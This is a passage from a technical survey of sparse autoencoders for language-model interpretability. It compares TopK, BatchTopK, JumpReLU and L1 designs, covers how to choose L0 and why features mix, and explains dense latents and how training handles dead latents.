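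The wider band plausibly explains the faster training, but the post does not test each change separately. It reports that Anthropic-style autoencoders also identified known concepts better than BatchTopK ones at high L0, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. We would expect this if latents benefit from having their own thresholds.

### Comparisons on language models

Most comparisons measure reconstruction at a given L0, and many also report how much the language model's loss rises when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Better reconstruction does not guarantee a better dictionary.

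#### TopK against L1 and Gated autoencoders

On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues compared designs with 32,768 latents over a range of L0 values. TopK reconstructed activations better than L1 and about as well as Gated autoencoders. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over L1 grew as the dictionaries became wider. With 131,072 latents, TopK degraded the language model's predictions less than any other design tested, including Gated. At an L0 of 128, TopK autoencoders preserved predictions better even than others with the same reconstruction error. Runs on GPT-4 were consistent with this, but the researchers were less confident in them.

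ProLU, one of the losing designs, also sets values below a learned threshold to zero. It uses a different approximate gradient from *Jumping Ahead*, and Gao and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty. JumpReLU did much better a month later with essentially the same activation function, so how researchers train a threshold seems to matter at least as much as whether they use one.

#### JumpReLU against TopK and Gated autoencoders

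Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B activations from 8 billion tokens, covering the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. At a given L0, the JumpReLU autoencoders consistently preserved the language model's predictions better than Gated ones, and as well as or slightly better than TopK ones. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it takes less compute to train. Their main results come from one model, although preliminary runs on the Pythia models gave similar results.

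The latents were about equally easy to interpret in all three designs. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders without knowing the design, and their ratings were similar across designs. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash described latents and then predicted their values from the descriptions. The predictions were slightly better on average for JumpReLU than for Gated autoencoders, but their accuracy varied far more between individual latents than between designs. The test was also easy, because Gemini predicted values on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions.

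TopK and JumpReLU both produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 latents, but each one can affect a large share of reconstructions because it fires so often.

#### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on residual stream activations for a billion tokens, from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used 3,072 to 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small and 16,384 for Gemma, with an L0 of 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK in nearly every comparison and usually also harmed the model's predictions less. This supports the idea that some tokens need more latents than others.

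The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Language model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | BatchTopK better at every L0 | BatchTopK better at every L0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better at every L0 | BatchTopK better only at an L0 of 16 |

A billion tokens may also have been too few for JumpReLU. If the original method needs about 2 billion, some of BatchTopK's advantage could come from stopping training too early. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained for eight times as long, but they did not compare JumpReLU with BatchTopK, which appeared later. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were interpretable.

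These results give little reason to expect well-trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders to differ much in reconstruction. BatchTopK is easier to use for someone who wants a particular L0. JumpReLU has a theoretical advantage if latents need different thresholds, and Anthropic's version is much easier to train.

### Learning the activation function

Newer research lets training choose the shape of the activation function. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, use a ratio of two polynomials:

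$$f_i=C_{\text{out}}\left[\frac{P(\pi_i/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(\pi_i/C_{\text{in}})}\right]_+ .$$

Here $P$ has degree 9 and $Q$ has degree 8, $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are learned scales, and the brackets set negative results to zero. $Q$ is constructed to be at least 1, so the denominator is never zero. All latents share the same function, which adds only 20 parameters to the autoencoder.

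Yin and colleagues start from a trained autoencoder. They first fit the ratio to its activation function, exactly for ReLU and approximately for JumpReLU and TopK. Then they train all the weights together while holding L0 near its original value. One run uses 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the number used to train the original autoencoders.

Any further training might improve an autoencoder, so they repeated the procedure with the activation function frozen. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, the squared errors (multiplied by 100) were:

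| Original autoencoder | L0 | Original error | Retrained, function frozen | Retrained, function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the L1 autoencoder, learning the activation function accounted for 93% of the improvement, and the increase in the language model's loss fell from 0.404 to 0.187. The function started as a plain ReLU and developed a steep rise just above zero, similar to the jump built into JumpReLU. Because the rise was learned in training, it is good evidence that a jump improves reconstruction.

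JumpReLU and TopK left much less room for improvement. Yin and colleagues tested 36 such autoencoders on Pythia-160M, lowering the error in 32, matching it in three and raising it in one. On Gemma 2 2B, they lowered it in 27 of 36 and raised it slightly in seven. For example, the error of a JumpReLU autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 712 fell from 0.468 to 0.464.

The largest error reductions come from codes that are not very sparse. The error of one L1 autoencoder for Pythia-160M fell by 75%, but its L0 was 501 in a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At an L0 of about 40, with 4,096 latents, the reduction was 25%. Yin and colleagues did not test BatchTopK, and they checked the latents only by testing whether a classifier using the whole code could still recognize known concepts. Its accuracy was 93.71%, compared with 93.69% before. The benefit is small for existing TopK or JumpReLU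 dictionaries, but older L1 dictionaries could gain much more.

### The four methods side by side

| | L1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers set | Penalty coefficient | L0 on every token | Average L0 in a batch | Penalty coefficient, or a target L0 |
| What they tune | The coefficient, until L0 is right | Auxiliary loss | Auxiliary loss; they estimate a threshold after training | The coefficient, the width of the band and the starting thresholds |
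| Shrinkage | Yes, and worst in relative terms for weak latents | None found | None expected, since there is no penalty on values | None from the L0 penalty; very little for strong latents with tanh |
| Variation in L0 between tokens | Yes | No | Yes, from 1 to over 80 in one case | Yes |
| Known failures | Many faint activations; can prefer a longer code with smaller values | Spends as many latents on simple tokens as on complex ones; reconstructs badly if $k$ rises far above its training value | Uses one threshold for all latents; L0 can drift after training | Slow and difficult to train in its original form; some latents fire on over 10% of tokens, as in TopK |

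## Choosing the value of L0

With TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, researchers can control L0 well, but they still have to choose its value. Many papers treat this as a free choice between a shorter description of each activation (lower L0) and a more accurate reconstruction (higher L0). Early results seemed to support this. When Cunningham and colleagues varied their L1 penalty, the sparsity-reconstruction curve was smooth, with no "knee" to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

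In *Sparse but Wrong*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that most public dictionaries have an L0 below it. Their case is strongest on artificial data, where they know the features and can count how many are active.

### Too low an L0 mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiment used 50 features at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions. Random correlations made some features occur together more or less often than chance. About 11 features were active on the average input, so the true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents, one for each feature. The autoencoder recovered every feature when its L0 was 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of several features, and the latents for common features were affected most.

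They also built a dictionary from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary, so training had achieved a lower error by learning the wrong directions.

A smaller experiment shows which features mix. It has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a sparse autoencoder from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latent for each of the other four features took on some of the first feature, with a positive sign if the correlation was positive and a negative sign if it was negative. These four latents took on none of one another's features.

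Latents that contain negative amounts of other features are particularly hard to interpret. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing features also explains some of the disappointing results from steering models with latents. Adding a mixed direction could push a model towards a combination that never occurs in training, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat and a bird at once.

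### A calculation with two features

Let $\mathbf p$ be a general feature and $\mathbf c$ a specific one that occurs only with it, like "starts with S" and "short". Their directions are orthogonal, and both features have strength 1 when present. In the example from *Sparse but Wrong*, $\mathbf p$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The true L0 is 1.2, but the autoencoder can use only one of its two latents at a time.

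If the latents point along $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$, the autoencoder misses $\mathbf c$ whenever both features are present. Suppose that the first latent turns towards $\mathbf c$, so that its direction becomes

$$\frac{0.6\,\mathbf p+0.4\,\mathbf c}{\sqrt{0.52}}\approx 0.83\,\mathbf p+0.55\,\mathbf c .$$

The squared errors are then:

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Mixed latent |
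|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathbf p$ alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent gives a somewhat larger error when $\mathbf p$ occurs alone but a much smaller one when both features are present, so the average error falls by more than half.

The calculation keeps the second latent fixed at $\mathbf c$, where it is useless because $\mathbf c$ never occurs alone. If this latent can change too, the directions $\mathbf p$ and $(\mathbf p+\mathbf c)/\sqrt2$ reconstruct every input perfectly, and this arrangement causes absorption. The example therefore understates how much a wrong dictionary can reduce the error, but it depends on $\mathbf c$ never occurring without $\mathbf p$.

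### What the proof explains

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for a TopK autoencoder with tied weights, no biases and any number of features at right angles. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ is active while feature $j$ is present but its own latent misses the top $k$. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. Starting from the correct dictionary, adding a small amount of feature $j$ to latent $i$'s direction changes the average error at the rate

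$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb E[m_i m_j\mid A].$$

Both strengths are positive, so the error falls. The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training that starts there moves away from it.

But the formula predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes compete for a place, whatever their correlation. The trained autoencoders showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. A remark after the proof attributes the sign of the mixing to the correlation, which conflicts with the proof's requirement that $m_i m_j$ be positive.

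The most likely explanation is that the trained autoencoders had a decoder bias. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input, so a latent only needs to correct for deviations from that average. Chanin and colleagues saw this in their research on hedging, when they trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features. When the features were independent, the bias included the missing feature at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs on which it occurred, and the latent did not mix it in.

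In another of their experiments, the missing feature was present on 10% of inputs with the latent's own feature and 20% of inputs without it, or 17.5% overall. A bias of 0.175 would be too high by 0.075 whenever the latent was active. The trained latent's direction included a negative amount of the missing feature, which corrects for this.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let $r_j$ be the amount of feature $j$ left over after reconstruction. If the bias has its best value, $r_j$ averages zero, and the rate of change becomes

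$$-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i,\,r_j),$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$. Now the sign depends on whether more or less of feature $j$ than usual is missing when latent $i$ is active. This fits all three results from the small experiment. Training the same autoencoders without a bias would be a simple test, since it should produce positive mixing even between features with a negative correlation.

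The proof also assumes TopK, while the experiments used BatchTopK. With TopK, the problem arises whenever any input has more than $k$ active features, so it would remain even if $k$ equalled the true average of 11. BatchTopK can use 15 latents on one input and 7 on another, so the correct dictionary reconstructs almost perfectly at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their experimental results to apply to TopK, but did not test this. Their theorem suggests that TopK would need a $k$ large enough for the inputs with the most active features, which is more latents than the other inputs need.

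### Sparsity-reconstruction curves

The companion post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* identifies two assumptions behind the usual curves: that the autoencoder with the lower error at a given L0 is better, and that any reasonably low L0 is equally valid. In the 50-feature experiment, the trained dictionary had lower error than a dictionary of the true features whenever L0 was below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to those features. A researcher relying on these curves could therefore reject a training method that found the true features.

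This casts some doubt on comparisons at a low L0. For example, Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. If those values are too low for the models they studied, part of the difference in error could come from how well each method mixes features.

Reconstruction quality can also be misleading near the right L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated more realistic artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including correlated and nested features. The true L0 was 34, and they trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents with an L0 between 15 and 45. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the features best despite poor reconstruction. When the features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the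 variance but its latents got worse, apparently because it used the accidental overlaps to reduce the error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider an L0 of 25 good for most of these dictionaries, although the data has a true L0 of 34. The lower value makes sense because the dictionaries are too narrow to hold every feature. In a version of the 50-feature experiment with only 25 latents, the best L0 was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. The correct L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width as well as the language model.

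Some trade-off remains. In *SynthSAEBench*, raising L0 increased recall (the share of a feature's occurrences on which its latent fires) but reduced precision (the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present). Someone screening for a rare but dangerous behaviour might accept more false alarms than someone who wants to explain a single prediction.

### Too high an L0

If an autoencoder is allowed to use more latents than there are active features, it can reconstruct the input perfectly in more than one way. Training may then settle on a wrong dictionary because the correct one does not give a lower error. In the 50-feature experiment, an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents.

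The damage was greater in an earlier experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that the latents were slightly wrong at an L0 of 6 and mostly broken at 8. Setting L0 too high did the most damage to latents for rare features, while setting it too low mainly damaged those for common features.

The same post tried adding the reconstruction errors from two values of L0, one too low and one too high:

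$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{4}+20\,\mathcal L_{8}.$$

This recovered all 20 features. The low-L0 term seems to rule out the wrong solutions that a high L0 allows, while the heavily weighted high-L0 term prevents mixing. Some mixing remained when the two terms had equal weights.

#### Starting high and coming down

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training on the 50-feature data, moving it gradually to 11 over 25,000 steps and keeping it there for another 5,000. The autoencoder ended up with the correct features when L0 started at 20, but still had many wrong latents when it started at 2. They explain that training at a low L0 favours mixed latents and leaves the autoencoder in a local minimum that is hard to escape; training at a high L0 allows wrong latents but doesn't favour them in the same way.

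This makes it safer to start with a high L0, but a high final L0 can still be harmful. In Bal's toy network, TopK recovered every feature at an L0 of 4 but only 23% of them at an L0 of 9.

### Measuring similarity in the decoder

Nobody can count the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for mixing in the dictionary itself. For a dictionary with $m$ directions, they calculate

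$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom m2}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(\mathbf d_i,\mathbf d_j)\big| ,$$

the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. With 32,768 latents, there are about 537 million pairs.

Mixing raises this average because many latents then contain some of the same features. If two latents each contain 0.3 of a third feature, their similarity is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, even if their own features are at right angles. By comparison, random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. Calculating the latents' average similarity requires only the decoder weights, not labelled text.

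On the 50-feature data, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the features had to overlap in 40 dimensions. JumpReLU autoencoders trained with Anthropic's method gave a similar curve, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients.

The argument for this measure assumes that the true features are at right angles to each other, or nearly so. Related features in a language model may instead have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues expect. The dictionary with the lowest average similarity might then not be the correct one, though a sharp rise in similarity at low L0 would still be a warning sign.

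### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, training each on 500 million tokens. They compared decoder similarity with sparse probing, in which a classifier predicts a known property of the text from a few latents. The benchmark has over 100 tasks.

In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that value. The Llama similarity curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve was almost flat over a long range above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, decoder similarity was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

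Most public dictionaries are much sparser. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked the dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, that had a recorded L0, and most were below 100. They conclude that researchers usually set L0 too low. This is plausible for dictionaries like those they trained on Gemma 2 2B, but the survey covers many models, and an L0 of 200 may not be right for a smaller model or a narrower dictionary.

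#### Why JumpReLU copes better with a high L0

At a high L0, JumpReLU autoencoders did much better than BatchTopK ones at sparse probing, and their decoder similarity rose much less. This is probably because the right threshold varies between latents, and only JumpReLU can adjust the threshold for each latent separately. With BatchTopK's single threshold, a high L0 may let some latents fire on noise while others still miss their feature.

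Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this by projecting activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK autoencoders for layer 12. If latents are mixed, arbitrary activations should have large positive and negative projections, which gives a wide distribution around zero. The distribution was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still around zero but had a separate hump of large positive values. They suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

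The learned thresholds also fit this account. As L0 increased, JumpReLU's thresholds became more varied and rose on average, while BatchTopK's single threshold fell. This shows that JumpReLU's training set different thresholds for different latents, but not that it set each one correctly.

### Evidence that points to other values

The best L0 depends on which test researchers use. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the match between single latents and known concepts first improved and then got worse as L0 increased. Raising L0 also concentrated the effect of switching off a latent on fewer of the model's predictions, which makes that effect easier to describe. But a higher L0 made latents harder to explain with short token patterns. These trends no longer held at an L0 of 512, which is close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions. At that L0, many latents fired very often.

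The probing result is consistent with the claim in *Sparse but Wrong* that very low and very high L0 are both bad. The result for token patterns seems to favour a lower L0, but patterns that are easy to describe don't necessarily match the language model's own features. A latent that fires only on one combination of features may be simpler to describe than two separate latents, even if the model represents the features separately.

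Another result suggests that width matters more than L0. Chanin and colleagues varied L0 between about 5 and 200 on Gemma 2 2B and found that it had only a small effect on hedging, the mixing of features that a narrow dictionary causes. However, they measured hedging by how existing latents changed when they added new ones. This test detects features that lack their own latent, but could miss mixing between features that already have one.

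Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that decoder similarity is better for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. They also tested only a few layers of two small models. Their experiments are good evidence against treating every low L0 as equally valid, but an L0 of 200 is only a starting point for other models and layers.

### Latents that fire all the time

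A low L0 discourages dense latents, those that fire on more than a tenth of tokens, but this may be a poor reason to choose a low L0. Many researchers regarded dense latents as faults of the training method. Experiments by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggest that they instead reflect structure in the activations. Using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers removed the space spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new one had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of other latents, many dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not eliminate dense latents.

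This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream. Many come in pairs with almost opposite directions. We would expect this if each pair represents a signal that can be positive or negative, because a single latent's activation cannot be negative.

Sun and colleagues also found that many dense latents have identifiable functions. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others respond to parts of speech or promote words that begin with a particular letter. One pair in layer 25 tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, and removing the pair's directions changed that uncertainty.

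Other dense latents are harder to interpret. Some in the middle layers affect the model's output and seem to track the current topic, but what they stand for changes from text to text. For example, one pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and used a language model to judge which of the pair's two topics the output matched. Its judgment was uncertain in 2–5% of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53–80% with examples from other texts.

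#### The share of L0 that dense latents use

The average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3, as much as 300 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. Two latents that represent opposite directions of the same signal can together add almost 1 if the signal is nearly always present.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found up to about 79 dense latents in a dictionary of 131,000, which would add at least 8 to L0. This would leave at most 12 active latents per token for everything else if the target L0 were 20, but would hardly matter if the target were 200. A target based only on how many specific concepts a token seems to involve is likely to be too low, because position, grammar and other general signals also need latents.

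Density can still indicate a problem. Latents generally become dense when L0 is close to the number of dimensions, and a mixed latent can fire often because it responds to several features. It would be a mistake either to remove every dense latent or to assume that each one represents a single concept.

### Shorter descriptions

Another way to choose L0 treats the code as a message. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, estimate how many bits someone would need to send an activation using a given dictionary. For each active latent, the message has to identify the latent and give its value. With $m$ latents and $B$ bits for each value, the length is at most about

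$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 m).$$

Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same accuracy usually requires a wider dictionary, and identifying each latent then takes more bits. The best combination of L0 and dictionary width gives the shortest message at a given reconstruction error.

For a GPT-2 small dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its message length as 13,993 bits, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as their formula does, gives about 2,006. The 25,000-latent dictionary still has the shortest message, though by much less than the published figure implies, and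 it is the only one of the three that does not reproduce the activation exactly.

An experiment on images of handwritten digits compared the description lengths of autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits, and narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

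Description length can also show when a merged latent is worthwhile. Suppose that Korean text and recipes each make up 10% of tokens. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for Korean text alone, recipes alone and Korean recipes. The three-latent code always has a lower L0 if the two ever occur together. If each latent is only on or off, the average lengths are:

| Korean recipes | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
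|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Separate latents give the shorter message at 1%, the rate expected by chance, but the merged latent gives the shorter message at 8%. Minimising description length therefore reduces unnecessary splitting, but it can still favour a merged latent when the language model has two features.

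*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare sparse codes for a vision model. Description length is less helpful for choosing L0 once the width is fixed, because changing L0 also changes the reconstruction error, and a fair comparison requires dictionaries with the same error. Researchers would have to vary both width and L0 to find combinations that give the same error, which takes many more training runs.

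### Letting L0 vary with the input

Several methods set the number of active latents separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity and converts this estimate into a value of $k$ between a chosen minimum and maximum. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train a small network alongside the autoencoder to predict $k$. They point out that a token with many strong pre-activations may not need many latents, since some of them may be redundant.

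Both methods still depend on values the researcher chooses, which are the two limits in *AdaptiveK* and the average $k$ around which the penalty takes effect in *SoftSAE*. They can distribute active latents better between simple and complex inputs, but if the total is too small, some features will still have no latent.

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to remove the need to choose L0. If the directions are at right angles, the squared latent values add up to the squared length of the activation, so their encoder adds latents, starting with the largest, until the two match. Its reconstruction error was comparable to that of TopK.

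The theory behind this is weak for large dictionaries. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap between two directions, the guarantee is

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf x\rVert^2}{1+\varepsilon(m-1)}\le\lVert\mathbf f\rVert^2\le\frac{\lVert\mathbf x\rVert^2}{1-\varepsilon(m-1)},$$

and the upper limit only makes sense if $\varepsilon(m-1)$ is below 1. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, it is at least 169. *Sparse but Wrong* adds that the method has a loss setting that may affect L0, and that in practice it seems to give a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

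### A procedure for choosing L0

No single measure settles the choice, but a series of training runs can rule out the worst values:

1. Decide on the language model, layer, training text and number of latents first. A change to any of them may change the best L0.
2. Train autoencoders at widely spaced values of L0, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, staying well below the number of dimensions. BatchTopK is convenient because it sets the average directly. For JumpReLU, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a controller in *SynthSAEBench* that adjusts the penalty during training to reach a target.
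3. Plot decoder similarity against L0 and discard the values below the sharp rise. If the rest of the curve is flat, treat all the values on it as candidates.
4. Test the candidates on labelled examples of concepts that matter for the project, checking precision and recall separately. If there are no labels, as may happen with a model trained on biological data, use a value just above the sharp rise.
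5. Add up the firing rates of the dense latents to see how much of L0 is left for rarer features. If they take up most of it, try a higher L0.
6. Start the final run above the chosen L0 and lower it gradually, leaving some training time at the final value. An automatic search that lowers L0 until decoder similarity stops falling worked well on artificial data, but on language models it needed so much tuning that separate runs are still more practical.

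## Training and the problem of dead latents

Training a sparse autoencoder often takes hundreds of thousands of steps. The most common problem is that latents stop firing. Researchers call a latent dead if it has not fired for a long stretch of training, and without countermeasures most latents in a wide dictionary can die.

### The training loop

The steps below mostly follow Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues:

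1. Initialise the weights. Set the decoder bias to the geometric median of a sample of activations, draw random decoder directions of length one, and set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder.
2. Draw a batch of activations from the shuffled data.
3. Run the forward pass to get the code and the reconstruction for each activation.
4. Compute the loss, which is the squared error averaged over the batch plus any sparsity penalty or auxiliary term.
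5. Compute the gradients, remove the part that would only change the length of a decoder direction, and update the weights with Adam.
6. Rescale every decoder direction to length one.
7. Record which latents fired, and flag any that have been silent for too long. Then return to step 2.

Adam keeps a running average $\bar g$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $s$ of the squared gradient. With a learning rate of $\eta$, it changes the weight by

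$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{s}+\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and its value normally hardly matters. In a sparse autoencoder, though, a latent may fire on only a few tokens in a batch, so its gradient averaged over the batch is tiny. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\sqrt s$, the latent barely learns. Gao and colleagues therefore used $6.25\times10^{-10}$ in many of their experiments, and a smaller value in some of the largest runs.

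### Batch size, learning rate and token budget

Published settings vary widely:

| Recipe | Tokens per batch | Learning rate | Learning rate schedule | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 0.00005 | Falls to zero over the last 20% | Rises over the first 5% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 131,072 | Depends on width | Constant | None (TopK) |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 32,768 | 0.0002 | Falls to zero over the last 20% | Rises over the whole run |
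| He and colleagues, 2026 | 20,480 | 0.0002 | Rises over the first 1,000 steps | Rises over the first 2,000 steps |

Large batches mainly make it easier to split the computation across many processors. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues reached about the same final error with different batch sizes after adjusting the other settings. The learning rates are only starting points, partly because Anthropic and Gao and colleagues scale activations differently.

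Wider dictionaries need more tokens and a lower learning rate. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before the error stopped improving grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, where $m$ is the number of latents, and slightly faster on GPT-4. The highest learning rate that still worked fell as $1/\sqrt m$. On GPT-2 small, a dictionary 16 times as wide therefore needs about 5.3 times as many tokens, a quarter of the learning rate and roughly 84 times as much computation.

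At a fixed L0, the average latent in the wider dictionary fires on a third as many tokens over the whole run as the average latent in the narrower one. If the trend continued indefinitely, latents would eventually have almost no tokens to learn from, so Gao and colleagues expect the trend to stop at some width. With an L0 of 32, the average latent in a dictionary of 16.8 million latents fires on about one token in 520,000.

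### Why dead latents stay dead

Let $\mathbf w_i$ be the encoder row of latent $i$. For one activation, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mathbf w_i}=2\,\mathbf d_i\cdot(\hat{\mathbf x}-\mathbf x)\;(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_{\text{dec}})\,\mathbb 1[f_i>0],\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mathbf d_i}=2f_i\,(\hat{\mathbf x}-\mathbf x).$$

Latent $i$ gets no gradient when $f_i=0$, so if it fires on no input, training cannot improve its own weights. The latent can recover only if the decoder bias changes or, with TopK, if competing latents become weaker.

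An L1 penalty makes latents more likely to die because it pushes a latent's activation down every time it fires. If the latent's direction does not yet reduce the error enough to offset this, the latent fires less and less until it stops. Many recipes therefore start with a weak penalty and increase it gradually. Bricken and colleagues also list a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and very long training as causes.

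In one test by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, which used 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures. In Anthropic's largest run of 2024, only 12 million of 34 million latents survived. OpenAI's run with 16 million latents ended with 7% dead, which is still more than a million. Dead latents waste memory and computation, and make the dictionary effectively narrower than its stated width.

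These percentages depend on how long a latent must be inactive to count as dead. OpenAI and Anthropic used 10 million tokens in 2024, while Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations. The threshold matters for rare features, because a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a given stretch of 10 million.

### Resampling

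Bricken and colleagues replaced dead latents with new ones aimed at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps:

1. Find the latents that did not fire in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Calculate the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, pick one of these inputs with a probability proportional to its squared loss, so that an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely.
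4. Scale the input to length one and use it as the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same vector for the encoder row, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the weights that changed.

The short encoder row makes the new latent fire only weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to other latents. Resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents that were probably interpretable. But it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

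Designs with learned thresholds also need to reset the threshold of each resampled latent. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces a training collapse at one site in SmolLM3-3B to resampled latents that kept their old thresholds. It reports that every run that reset the thresholds was stable over its recorded period, while every run that did not became at least partly unstable.

### Starting with a transposed encoder

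When the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, each latent fires on inputs that point partly along its own direction, so it can help reconstruct them from the first step. If the two start out unrelated, a latent fires on inputs that its direction may do nothing to reconstruct, and training pushes it down. This plausibly explains why the transposed start works, though the experiments mainly measured its effect. Gao and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the final error, and they attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to the transposed start and an auxiliary loss together.

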